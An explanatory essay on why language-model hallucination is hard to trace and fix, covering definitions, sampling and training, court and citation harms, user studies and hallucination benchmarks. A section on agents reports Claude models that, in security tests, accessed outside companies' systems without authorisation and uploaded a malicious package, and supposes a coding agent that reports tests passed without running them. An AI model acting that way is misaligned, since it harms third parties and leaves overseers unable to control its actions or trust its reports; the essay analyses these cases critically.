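# Why hallucination in large language models is hard to trace and hard to fix

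## What a hallucination is and how a model comes to produce one

A large language model is a program that produces text one small piece at a time, using patterns learned from a very large body of writing. ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek are chat assistants that run on such models. A hallucination is a plausible statement that a model presents as if known, but that is false or not supported by its source. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) traces the word to computer vision, where it first referred to something useful, such as filling in plausible detail to sharpen an image.

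*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech ran in May 2025. They asked DeepSeek-V3, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek which anyone can download, for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday. The prompt requested the day and month in figures, and only if the model knew the date. Three attempts returned "03-07", "15-06" and "01-01". All three were wrong, since Kalai, the paper's lead author, was born in autumn. The answers were in the requested format, but the model should not have given a date it didn't know. Nothing about "15-06" marks it as a guess, so a user who asked only once would have had little reason to doubt it. Longer answers can go wrong in the same way. When the researchers asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, each gave a plausible title and a different year, and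 all the titles and years were wrong.

### Which answers count

Early research on hallucination mostly concerned systems that worked from a document. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) collected five one-sentence summaries of each of 500 BBC articles, four by machine and one by a journalist, and had annotators mark every span that the article did not support. They called a span intrinsic if it misrepresented material in the article and extrinsic if it added material from outside. Ji and colleagues defined the terms slightly differently, calling a hallucination intrinsic if it contradicts the source and extrinsic if it cannot be checked against the source. Neither definition depends on whether the statement is true in the wider world.

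A chatbot asked for someone's birthday has no source article to be faithful to, so researchers have extended the existing terms to cover this case. Kalai and colleagues use "extrinsic" for statements that contradict the training data or external reality. In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) apply it only to statements inconsistent with the training data. *Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?* (2025) uses a clearer pair of terms. A faithfulness hallucination departs from the source, whether or not it is true, and a factuality hallucination makes a false claim about the world, regardless of what the source says.

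Knowing whether the prompt already contained what the model needed helps in diagnosing an error. The birthday had to come from outside the prompt. Kalai and colleagues also asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, and that prompt contained the whole word. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 still answered 2 or 3. More facts in training would not obviously help there, and the place to look is how the model handles its input.

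An unsupported statement can still be true. One of the summarisers that Maynez and colleagues trained correctly added the year, 2016, to a summary about a London mayoral election, although the article never gave it. Maynez and colleagues call this a factual hallucination and accept it where it improves the summary. Ji and colleagues report that most researchers are warier, because a reader cannot check such additions against the source. Their caution has some basis, since over 90% of the extrinsic additions that Maynez and colleagues' annotators found were wrong.

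False answers also have different causes, which call for different repairs. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, focus on answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed, the number that starts off a program's random draws. For example, when asked about the drug sotorasib, a model given identical instructions sometimes names the right molecular target and sometimes a close variant. They distinguish these answers from consistent errors learned from bad data, "lies" in pursuit of a reward, and systematic failures of reasoning. They think that using one name for all of these is unhelpful.

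Kalai's birthday is an example of the arbitrary kind, because the model's answer changed each time. A model that had learned the popular belief that people use only a tenth of their brains would repeat it on every attempt, so asking again would not reveal the error. The model would be lying about the birthday only if it held the correct date in some usable form and output another one. The three different dates make that unlikely but do not rule it out.

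The boundary between hallucinations and ordinary mistakes is the least settled. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) counts an error as a hallucination only if the output implies something false about the world. Under this definition, a web-browsing agent hallucinates if it reports clicking a button that does not exist, but makes a planning error if it has the page right and picks a poor plan. Kalai and colleagues list the letter-count error as a hallucination, though Farquhar and colleagues could reasonably class it as a failure of reasoning.

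Liu and colleagues want evaluators to state three things before they call anything a hallucination: the reference world (a document, a database, the real world), the part of it that the model can see, and which source takes precedence in a conflict. Each claim in an output is then labeled true, false or unknown, and one false claim makes the output a hallucination. This approach is useful, but it does not quite cover the older definitions, as Liu and colleagues hope it will. An addition that the source neither supports nor contradicts is labeled unknown, so it does not count as a hallucination, although Ji and colleagues would count it. An evaluator can include it only by treating whatever the source omits as false. Liu and colleagues also exclude "incentive errors", where a model may have some internal sign of its own uncertainty but training has pushed it to answer anyway. Nobody can tell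 from the three dates alone whether the birthday answers are incentive errors.

The table applies these distinctions to five answers, including those about the birthday and the mayoral election. The vaccine example comes from Ji and colleagues, the Olympics example from Bang and colleagues, and the Sherlock Holmes example from Liu and colleagues.

| Answer | Against its source | Against the world | Verdict |
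|---|---|---|---|
| Kalai's birthday is 15 June | No source in the prompt | False | Hallucination, of the arbitrary kind |
| A summary dates the approval of the first Ebola vaccine to 2021; the article gives 2019 | Contradicts it | False | Hallucination |
| A summary adds the correct year, 2016, to a report on an election | Goes beyond it | True | Hallucination if the source is the standard; otherwise not |
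| Asked in December 2024 for the latest Summer Olympics, a model whose training text ends in September 2023 names Tokyo | No source in the prompt | False | Disputed |
| A passage puts Holmes at 221B Baker Street; the model answers that Holmes is fictional and has no real address | Contradicts it | True | Hallucination to a summarisation researcher, a correct answer to a researcher on open questions |

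Researchers disagree most about the Olympics answer. Paris had already held the 2024 Games when the question was asked, so the answer was false, and it is a hallucination under any definition based on plausible falsehood. Bang and colleagues would call it a failure of factuality, not a hallucination, because it agrees with everything in the model's training data. Their reason is partly practical. A model that learns to abstain when unsure will hallucinate less, even if it learns no new facts, but correcting outdated knowledge requires new information.

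That is a good reason to keep the two apart in a diagnosis, but a weaker reason to avoid the word "hallucination", since the answer misleads the user either way. The narrow definition is also hard to apply because it requires knowing what was in the training data. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) points out that, for popular question sets such as TriviaQA and SimpleQA, nobody has generally established that a given model's training data contain the answers. DeepSeek has published the weights of DeepSeek-V3 but not its training text, so an outsider cannot rule out that some page in it gives 15 June as Kalai's birthday.

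Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, object to the word "hallucination" because in psychiatry it means a perception without a stimulus, and language models perceive nothing. They prefer "confabulation", the production of a false memory with no intent to deceive, which doctors see in some patients with dementia or brain injury. NIST, the US standards agency, also uses "confabulation", but its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) applies the term to any confident falsehood, as well as to departures from the prompt and self-contradiction. Farquhar and colleagues use it much more narrowly, for arbitrary errors. *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* finds that models resemble confabulating patients in their observable behaviour, the filling of gaps, but that the underlying mechanisms are fundamentally different.

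A group of philosophers has argued for the term "bullshit", in Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech produced without concern for whether it is true. On this view, a model produces false sentences by the same process as true ones. *Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?* replies that Frankfurt's concept does not fit a system that is not an agent. The philosophers also have a milder version, which requires indifference to truth but not an intention to mislead. Even that version fits poorly with a finding, cited by Kalai and colleagues, that a model's internal activations carry information about whether its answers are correct.

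### How a model produces an answer

Before a model can process a prompt, software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each with a number. DeepSeek-V3 receives DEEPSEEK as D, EEP, SEE and K. This may be part of the reason it has trouble counting the Ds, because the numbers don't show how the tokens are spelled. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, spells the word letter by letter and reliably finds one D.

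From the tokens so far, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A formula then turns the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

Here z(i) is the score of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is a setting called the temperature. The program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation for the next one. Suppose the vocabulary had only two tokens, with scores of 2 and 1. At a temperature of 1, the higher-scoring token has a 73% chance of being drawn. At 0.5 it has an 88% chance, and near zero the program almost always draws it.

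For the birthday prompt, the first draw might yield "15". The model's next calculation includes "15" in the text, and the most likely continuation is a hyphen and then a month. The model does not check a record of birthdays at any step. The three dates differed because the draw is random. At a temperature near zero, the model would most likely have given the same wrong date all three times, and the test for arbitrariness would not have detected the error.

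A stack of layers computes the scores. Each token enters the stack as a vector, a list of numbers, and each layer updates the vectors in two steps. The attention step adds information from earlier positions to the vector at each position. At the end of the birthday prompt, for example, it can combine the name, the word "birthday" and the required format. The feedforward step then updates the vector at each position separately, using units called neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the vector, turns the sum into a number called its activation, and adds its own fixed pattern to the vector in proportion to that activation.

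Researchers call this design the Transformer. The fine-tuned GPT model that Maynez and colleagues tested in 2020 had 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads (attention calculations that run side by side) and 3,072 neurons, or about 37,000 neurons across all layers. According to *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), the far larger DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights, the adjustable numbers in these calculations, and uses 37 billion of them for each token.

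Training sets the model's weights automatically. In pretraining, the first stage, the model processes a large corpus (14.8 trillion tokens for DeepSeek-V3) and at each position outputs probabilities for the next token. The training program computes a loss, −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 1 in 365 gives a loss of 5.9. The program then adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Repeating this an enormous number of times produces a base model.

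Pretraining teaches a model what is true only indirectly. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that the corpus does not label statements as true or false, so the model gets only examples of fluent language. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a text that begins "Adam Tauman Kalai was born on". In human writing a date nearly always comes next, so pretraining favours a date, whether or not the corpus contains the right one. There is a statistical theory of why some facts of this kind are unlearnable.

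Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers first train it on example answers, then use reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers, a scoring procedure rates them, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. DeepSeek-V3 went through both steps. Developers also use post-training to encourage abstention, which means declining to give a specific answer, for example by outputting "I don't know". The model has no separate component for abstention, so developers encourage it by adjusting the same weights that pretraining produced.

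Calibration helps explain how a model can hold well-founded uncertainty and still output a confident falsehood. A model is well calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about a fraction t of the statements to which it gives probability t are true. Similarly, if a weather forecaster is well calibrated, it rains on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast of rain.

A well-calibrated model can still be inaccurate. A model with no information about Kalai's birthday could assign each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. It would be perfectly calibrated, but a date drawn from those probabilities would be wrong 364 times out of 365. The user would see only the date, such as "15-06", without its probability. Base models are often well calibrated in practice. The pretrained GPT-4 model was well calibrated in OpenAI's measurements on multiple-choice questions, which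 Kalai and colleagues reprint. They note that reinforcement learning can make a model less calibrated.

### Monolithic models and ordinary software

A model of this kind is monolithic, meaning that one set of weights, trained as a whole, holds the facts, the language skill and the judgement of when to answer. This is also true of DeepSeek-V3, even though it is a "mixture of experts". Its designers divided most of its feedforward layers into blocks, and each token passes through only a few of them, so only 37 billion of its 671 billion weights are active at a time. But training determined what each block does, and the designers did not assign one to recalling birthdays or another to admitting ignorance.

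By contrast, if a program that looks up birthdays in a database returns 15 June for Kalai, an engineer can check whether the date in his row is wrong, or step through the code to find the line that fetched the wrong row. If the row is missing, the program returns nothing, because a programmer wrote an instruction for that case. Correcting the row doesn't change anyone else's birthday.

Kalai and colleagues describe a system that would never hallucinate. It combines a fixed database of questions and answers with a calculator, and answers "I don't know" to everything else. It could give the chemical symbol for gold and the sum of 3 and 8, but it would be useless for most of what people want from a chatbot.

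Anyone with enough hardware can download DeepSeek-V3 and log every multiplication that produced "15-06", so secrecy is not the main obstacle to tracing an error in a model. The log would contain tens of billions of operations per token, none of them with a label such as "Kalai" or "guess". Large conventional programs also have baffling bugs, but their parts usually have a documented purpose that an engineer can test them against.

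### Four meanings of "the cause"

The model may have answered "15-06" because of a text in its training data or because a text was missing. Perhaps no page in the corpus gave Kalai's birthday, or perhaps a page gave 15 June as the birthday of someone with a similar name. The direct test would be to add the missing page or remove the misleading one, retrain the model and ask again.

Someone asking why a model hallucinated may instead be asking about the training objective, the quantity that training pushed up or down. Pretraining lowered the model's loss on predicting the next token, and a date is likely to follow a request for a birthday. Later training may have given a lucky guess a higher score than declining to answer. Researchers can test whether the objective is responsible by changing the scoring while keeping the training texts the same.

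On a third reading, the cause is a set of weights, the particular numbers inside the trained model that turned this prompt into high probabilities for dates and a low one for "I don't know". An investigator can look for them by altering some weights and checking whether the answer changes.

Finally, "the cause" can mean the details of one run, including the exact wording of the prompt, the temperature and the random draws. Repeating the question is enough to test for these, and in Kalai's case the model gave a different date each time.

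All four explanations can be true of the same false answer, because they explain different things about it. The random draw explains why the model gave 15 June on one attempt and 3 July on another. A gap in the corpus would explain why it did not give the autumn date. The objectives help explain why it gave a date at all when the prompt allowed it to abstain. Training on the corpus under those objectives set the weights, which the model uses to produce its answer. The repairs also differ. Drawing again replaces one wrong date with another. Adding Kalai's birthday to the corpus enough times for the model to learn it would correct that answer, but would not help with other people whose birthdays are missing from the corpus.

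## Judging whether hallucination is the central reliability problem

A language model that gives the wrong birthday for someone does little damage. How much effort researchers should spend on the causes of this kind of error depends on how much harm it does in other settings, and on whether other failures of language models do more.

The main argument for calling hallucination the central reliability problem is that it is hard to spot. When an ordinary program fails, it often crashes or prints an error message, so the user knows to look for a problem, but a false answer such as "15-06" comes with no such warning.

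When a model gives no sign of which answers are doubtful, a user can catch every error only by checking every answer. If one answer in 100 is false and the model marks its doubtful ones, the user may need to check only a handful. Lowering the error rate does not remove the need for a signal. At one false answer in 1,000, a careful user without one has to do a thousand checks to be sure of finding a single error, and many people would reasonably give up before then.

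### Harm in law, science and business

The best-known examples of hallucination come from the courts. In 2023, a Manhattan judge sanctioned two lawyers for filing a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up, according to Hicks (2026) in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, has since built a public database of similar decisions, *AI Hallucination Cases*. It covers decisions in which the court found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated material and, as an exception, some in which AI use was not confirmed. The count had reached 2,334 by 23 November 2026, according to Robert (2026) in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. Most of the decisions involve people representing themselves, who often turn to AI because they cannot get a lawyer (Hicks, 2026).

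The database grew from 149 cases in June 2025 to 690 in mid-December, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). In 2026 the quarterly counts fell from 462 to 435 and then 376, with 117 so far in the fourth quarter. Charlotin told Robert that better models and tools explain most of the decline. Some of it may also be due to delays in finding cases. The 2026 counts add up to 1,390, which leaves about 940 cases from earlier years, well above the 690 in the database in mid-December 2025. Charlotin probably found many of those earlier decisions late, and the counts for recent quarters may also grow.

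These numbers can't be used to calculate a rate, because nobody knows how many filings AI helped to write, and the database leaves out fake citations that judges missed. Charlotin started the database to find out whether hallucinations were a real issue, and says, "I don’t think there are that many cases, all things considered." But the burden of checking falls more widely. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes a change to court rules that requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist, whether or not they used AI.

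The data on scientific papers are much better. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, looked for references to works that do not exist. They extracted 111 million references from 2.5 million papers, mostly from 2020 onwards, on three preprint servers (arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN) and in PubMed Central, an archive of journal articles. They searched for each reference's title in two large scholarly indexes, used a language model to remove non-academic references and clean up garbled titles, and looked up the rest on Google Scholar.

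Some genuine references always fail a search like this because of formatting errors or obscure sources. Zhao and colleagues therefore used the share of unmatched references before chatbots came into wide use as a baseline, and counted only the excess above it. They did not label any individual reference as a hallucination. The table gives their estimates for August 2025.

| Collection | Excess share of references | Estimated number that month |
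|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

If the trend held to the end of the year, the four collections gained 146,932 invented references in 2025. The evidence that language models caused this is indirect but fairly strong. The rate was stable until late 2022 and climbed most steeply from mid-2024, and fields whose abstracts showed more signs of AI writing also had more invented references (a correlation of 0.44 across arXiv's subfields). The total is probably too low, because the method detects only titles that do not exist. It misses real papers cited for claims they never make, which Zhao and colleagues believe is the more common problem.

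The invented references are also spread thinly across papers. On arXiv, the share of papers in which up to a tenth of the references were unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points over the period, while the share in which at least half were unmatched rose by only 0.1 points. In August 2025, about one arXiv reference in 256 was invented. Because the invented references are few and unmarked, a reader who spot-checks several references in an affected paper will usually find that they are real.

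Professional reviewers also missed most of the invented references. An estimated 79% of those submitted to arXiv got past its moderators, although checking references is not really the moderators' job. Journals have more responsibility to check them. Zhao and colleagues found the published versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references, and 85% of the invented references were still there.

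On the other hand, authors seem to catch many errors before submission. In earlier experiments that Zhao and colleagues cite, models asked for references invented between 20% and 91% of them, far above any rate in the table. Part of the gap must exist because authors found some references without a model's help. No one measured how much harm the remaining invented references did. A missing source wastes a reader's time, but the paper's conclusions may still be right.

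Evidence from business is mostly anecdotal. Hale (2026), in *A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full*, reported in June that a publication about AI by KPMG, the accounting and consulting firm, was full of AI hallucinations. In the same article, GPTZero warned that invented citations are on the rise, though it sells software for detecting AI-written text and so has a commercial interest in that message. The KPMG case shows that such errors can get through at a large professional firm, but not how often this happens.

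### Whether users notice

The claim that users get no signal is partly about people, and several experiments bear on it. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes one by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar, who told 477 participants that they were testing a new AI health assistant. Each participant sent it one prompt from a prepared list and received false information in either a more or a less conversational style. Some of it was absurd, such as the claim that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer. Participants found the conversational version more credible even when the information was blatantly wrong.

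Liao and Sundar also varied the help participants got. Some saw a small warning icon, some had to click a button that checked the answer, some could click it if they chose, and some got nothing. The icon made no difference. Trust fell only among people who clicked, and nearly half of those who had the choice did so. Where clicking was optional, the people who clicked may have been more sceptical from the start, so the button may explain only part of the drop. The icon result is more worrying, because a small warning is the easiest safeguard for a developer to add.

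Whether people check a chatbot's answers seems to depend more on the person than on the answer. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave people fact-checking tools alongside a chatbot and found that some always used them and others never did. Many participants still relied on wrong answers despite having the tools, and a warm manner in the chatbot made them agree with its errors more often.

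Users do notice some hallucinations, however. *Fakes of Varying Shades* (Nahar, Seo and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 419 people rated hallucinated text as less truthful than genuine text, and warnings helped them tell the two apart. These warnings may have worked where the icon failed because a warning before a rating task gets more attention than an icon beside a chat. *Can you imagine?* (Bernhard, Brendel and Lichtenberg, 2025) found that hallucinations lowered customers' satisfaction with a service chatbot, though less so when the chatbot seemed human. The drop in satisfaction suggests that at least some customers noticed the hallucinations.

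A chatbot's manner can make people more or less susceptible to its errors. Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin, in *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, had people take a difficult quiz with a chatbot's help, and those with a polite chatbot were less susceptible. Together, the experiments support a weaker claim than "no signal". People notice some of the errors, but how many depends on the presentation and the person, and they are too unreliable to be the safeguard.

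### How errors compound

Small error rates matter more when a task has many steps. An agent, a model that carries out a task by taking a series of actions, might search for documents, extract figures and write a report. If each of n steps is right with probability p, and errors at different steps are independent, the whole task is free of error with probability p^n. With p = 0.99 and n = 50, this is 0.99^50 ≈ 0.605, so about 39% of tasks contain at least one error. For 95% of 50-step tasks to be free of error, each step would have to be right about 99.9% of the time.

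Real steps are rarely independent, and this can greatly change the share of tasks that are free of error. Suppose one task in 100 concerns a subject that the training data did not cover, and the model gets every step of that task wrong but makes no mistakes on the other 99. Each step is still right 99% of the time on average, but 99% of tasks are free of error. If instead no task ever contained more than one error, half of all tasks would have one. With a per-step reliability of 99%, the share of error-free tasks can therefore be anywhere from 50% to 99%, and the 61% figure, which assumes independence, is near the low end.

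An early mistake can also cause later ones. If the agent copies a wrong date at step 3, every calculation that uses the date will be wrong. This makes failed runs worse, but it does not change the chance of a perfect run, provided that the 99% describes steps taken when all earlier steps were right.

Checks along the way help a lot. A coding agent can run its program and fix what breaks. If such checks catch and fix nine errors in ten, the error rate per step falls from 1% to 0.1%, and about 95% of 50-step tasks end without an error. But an invented fact in a report doesn't make anything break, so the agent would need some other way to find it.

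Errors in published papers can compound across authors similarly. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of Google Scholar entries that match no real publication but are already cited in other papers. An author who searches for a suspicious title may find it there and conclude that it is real. The audit has the same weakness, since it accepted titles that Google Scholar showed as cited by several papers. Language models also train on open-access papers, so future models could learn the invented references, although Zhao and colleagues did not test this.

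### Failures in agents that act

Agents are the strongest case against calling hallucination the central reliability problem, because they can do damage without stating anything false. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside companies' real systems during security tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. In one incident, a model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

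The testers had given the models a false premise, so the models did not hallucinate it. Anthropic concluded that the models pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and two faults in the models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. It also mentions a separate test by the UK government's AI Security Institute, in which a Claude model took unauthorised actions on the live internet. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so a configuration mistake cannot explain that case. Better factual knowledge would not obviously have prevented any of these incidents.

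The break-ins were rare. The first three spanned six of 141,006 test runs, or about one run in 23,500, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic admits Claude isn't "perfectly aligned" after AI models went rogue* (2026). Comparing this rate with the one arXiv reference in 256 means very little, because a run is a long series of actions while a reference is a single line, and one break-in can harm its victim far more than a missing source harms a reader. The tests also ran without the safeguards that Anthropic builds into its released models.

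Misreported work is harder to classify. Suppose a coding agent reports that all tests passed when it never ran them. The false report counts as a hallucination, but if training had rewarded the agent for appearing to finish, Farquhar and colleagues would group it with "lies" in pursuit of a reward. Counting such reports as hallucinations makes hallucination seem more central to the failures of agents.

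A ranking of failures in deployed systems by frequency and damage would help settle whether hallucination is the central reliability problem. There does not seem to be a reliable ranking, and the available records would be a poor basis for one. For example, Newsroom America carried a report in December 2026 about a database of documented AI failures. The database included a court case even though the lawyer denied using generative AI and the court never established that AI was responsible.

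Developers have far more data, but they choose what to search for and what to publish. Anthropic's first search for break-ins missed a set of transcripts that contained the fourth incident. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that the first pass had flagged, and found no other case as severe. The search was impressive, and Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the results. But Anthropic was searching its own records, partly with its own model, and looked for only one kind of failure. The results don't show how break-ins compare with false statements in everyday use.

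### What "central" can fairly mean

The evidence does not establish that hallucination is the central reliability problem, if "central" means the most frequent failure or the most damaging one. The court database gives no total against which to compare its cases, the citation audit did not measure harm, and neither covers agents.

It is easier to defend a claim limited to facts that people cannot easily verify. For these, hallucination is plausibly the main limit on how far people can rely on a model, because a modest error rate forces them either to check everything or to accept errors they can't see. How much this matters depends on the work. A citation is among the easiest claims to check, since it either exists or does not. Zhao and colleagues argue that hallucinations must be more common in clinical notes and policy memos, where no index exists to check them against. This seems likely,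 but they inferred it from the scientific literature and did not measure it.

The claim that hallucination is the central reliability problem is weaker for agents. False statements still matter, partly because a supervisor who relies on an agent's own account of its work may miss its other failures. But a supervisor can also read the record of what the agent did, which is how Anthropic found the break-ins.

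## Measuring how often a model hallucinates

Anyone trying to stop a model from hallucinating needs to count its false answers, at least to find out whether a fix worked. The tester collects questions with known answers, decides whether the model may use tools such as web search, grades each response as correct, wrong or abstained, and uses a formula to turn the counts into a score. Each of these choices affects the result, and the formula alone can make two models look almost equal or very far apart.

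### Accuracy, errors and abstentions

Suppose a model gives c correct answers and w wrong ones, and abstains a times, so that the number of questions is N = c + w + a. Four measures are in common use:

- accuracy = c / N
- error rate = w / N
- hallucination rate = w / (w + a)
- net score = 100 × (c − w) / N

Accuracy penalizes a wrong answer and an abstention equally. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model did not answer correctly. The net score subtracts a point for each wrong answer and nothing for an abstention.

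Kalai and colleagues compare two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The bottom two rows of the table are calculated from their figures.

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct (accuracy) | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong (error rate) | 26% | 75% |
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
| Hallucination rate | 26/78 ≈ 33% | 75/76 ≈ 99% |
| Net score | −4 | −51 |

On accuracy, o4-mini scores slightly higher than gpt-5-thinking-mini, 24% to 22%. But o4-mini answered nearly every question and got 75% wrong, while gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on about half and got 26% wrong. A small penalty for wrong answers reverses the ranking. If a correct answer earns one point, a wrong one loses k points and an abstention scores zero, the two models tie when 22 − 26k = 24 − 75k, which gives k ≈ 0.04. gpt-5-thinking-mini is therefore preferable if a wrong answer does at least a twentieth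 as much harm as a correct answer does good.

Published "hallucination rates" do not all use the same denominator. Kalai and colleagues use the phrase for the error rate, so their figures for these two models are 26% and 75%, not 33% and 99%. According to Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified*, Google scores its cleaned-up version of the test by the harmonic mean (an average that stays close to the lower number) of accuracy and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. By that measure the two models would score about 30% and 24%, which puts the more cautious one ahead but hides most of the difference in false answers.

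### How AA-Omniscience works

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, has published hallucination rates for leading models since November 2025, using a test called AA-Omniscience. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe how they built it. An automated system running on OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote 6,000 questions from authoritative sources, covering 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the sciences and the humanities. The system tried the questions on models from many companies to check that the questions were hard enough, and rewrote or dropped ambiguous ones. For example, one draft asked which case had addressed remoteness of damage in contract law. Many cases have, so the system added the court, the Privy Council, and the year, 2020.

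The models get no documents and no tools. Their instructions say that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer, so a high hallucination rate can't be explained by a model not being told it could abstain. Each model answers each question once. One run gives a stable total, since scores barely changed when Jackson and colleagues ran the test ten times on a sample of models, but it can't distinguish arbitrary errors from consistent ones.

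Another language model then compares each response with the answer key and gives it one of four grades. For example, one question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, and the answer in the key is 24.8. A response of "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and a statement that the model isn't certain counts as not attempted. Partially correct answers count in the denominator of the hallucination rate, as abstentions do, so they lower the rate.

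Artificial Analysis first called its net score the Omniscience Index. On this index, answering raises a model's score on average only when the answer is more than 50% likely to be right. At launch, only three of the 36 models scored above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. A program that answered "I don't know" to everything would have come fourth. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this flaw and suggest that a future version could halve the penalty for wrong answers.

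The launch results also show why a hallucination rate should be reported with accuracy. Claude 4.5 Haiku had a hallucination rate of only 26%, compared with 81% for GPT-5, but it answered 16% of the questions correctly. It therefore got about 22% of them wrong (26% of the remaining 84%), more than it got right.

### Results since November 2025

Google's Gemini models show the largest change.

| Model | Results from | Question set | Accuracy | Hallucination rate |
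|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | Version 1 | 53% | 88% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | Version 1 | 53% | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Late 2026 | Version 1.1 | Not above about 66% (inferred below) | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Late 2026 | Version 1.1 | Not above about 66% (inferred below) | 4% |

The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that Gemini 3 Pro took first place with a net score of 13 because it answered far more questions correctly than its rivals. Its 88% hallucination rate covers only the 47% of questions it failed to get right. It answered 88% of those wrongly, which comes to about 41% of all questions.

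Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview* (2026) reports that the next model has about the same accuracy as its predecessor and a hallucination rate of 50%. Wrong answers therefore fell from about 41% of all questions to about 24%. Nearly all of this improvement came from the model declining to answer more of the questions it would have got wrong.

The two Gemini 4 results, from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, are not strictly comparable with the earlier ones because the company moved to a new set of 3,000 questions in October 2026. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company removed questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had published, corrected others that were ambiguous or had errors, and added new ones. Most models scored lower as a result.

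Even so, the change of questions probably explains little of the fall from 50% to 4%. A question that a model answers correctly does not enter its hallucination rate, so dropping easy questions lowers accuracy much more than it changes the rate. The new and corrected questions could have changed the rate somewhat, but are very unlikely to have changed it by 46 points. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) also lists less hallucination as one of two reasons for that model's gains on the company's overall index. Changes in training may have produced the improvement without adding any knowledge.

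A model can have a very low hallucination rate with little knowledge. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model by current standards, has the third-lowest rate on version 1.1, at 8%. Jackson and colleagues found earlier that, among models with published weights, larger models are more accurate but do not consistently have lower hallucination rates. Kalai and colleagues suggest one reason why a small model may more easily identify the limits of its knowledge. A model with no knowledge of Māori can abstain when asked a question in that language, but a model with a little knowledge of it has to estimate how reliable that knowledge is.

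### The most accurate model still guesses

Claude Fable 5.2 leads version 1.1 on both accuracy (79%) and net score (67). The difference between the two, 12%, is the share of questions it got wrong. In total, 21% of its answers were wrong or missing, so its hallucination rate is 12/21, or about 57%. Because the published scores are rounded to whole numbers, the true rate could be anywhere from 51% to 63%. Sampling error adds a margin of roughly four points either way, because the rate is based on only about 630 of the 3,000 questions. That margin will grow as models improve and leave fewer questions unanswered or wrong.

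So even the model that answers the most questions correctly gives a false answer more often than not when it doesn't give a correct one. Users see a lower rate of false answers, because most of the answers they get are right. If we ignore partially correct answers, Fable 5.2 answered 91% of the questions, and about 13% of those answers were false.

Gemini 4 Argon is at the other extreme, with a hallucination rate of 4%. Artificial Analysis lists three settings of Fable 5.2 in the top three places on net score, the lowest with 64, so Argon scored at most 64. Given its hallucination rate, its accuracy is therefore at most about 66%. It gives fewer correct answers than Fable 5.2 but also far fewer wrong ones.

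Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If Argon's accuracy were 60%, a figure chosen only for illustration, it would be wrong on 1.6% of the questions, and it would be better than Fable 5.2 once a wrong answer did about 1.8 times as much harm as a correct answer did good. A lawyer who may be sanctioned for citing one invented case would probably put the harm well above that ratio. Someone collecting ideas to check later might put it close to zero.

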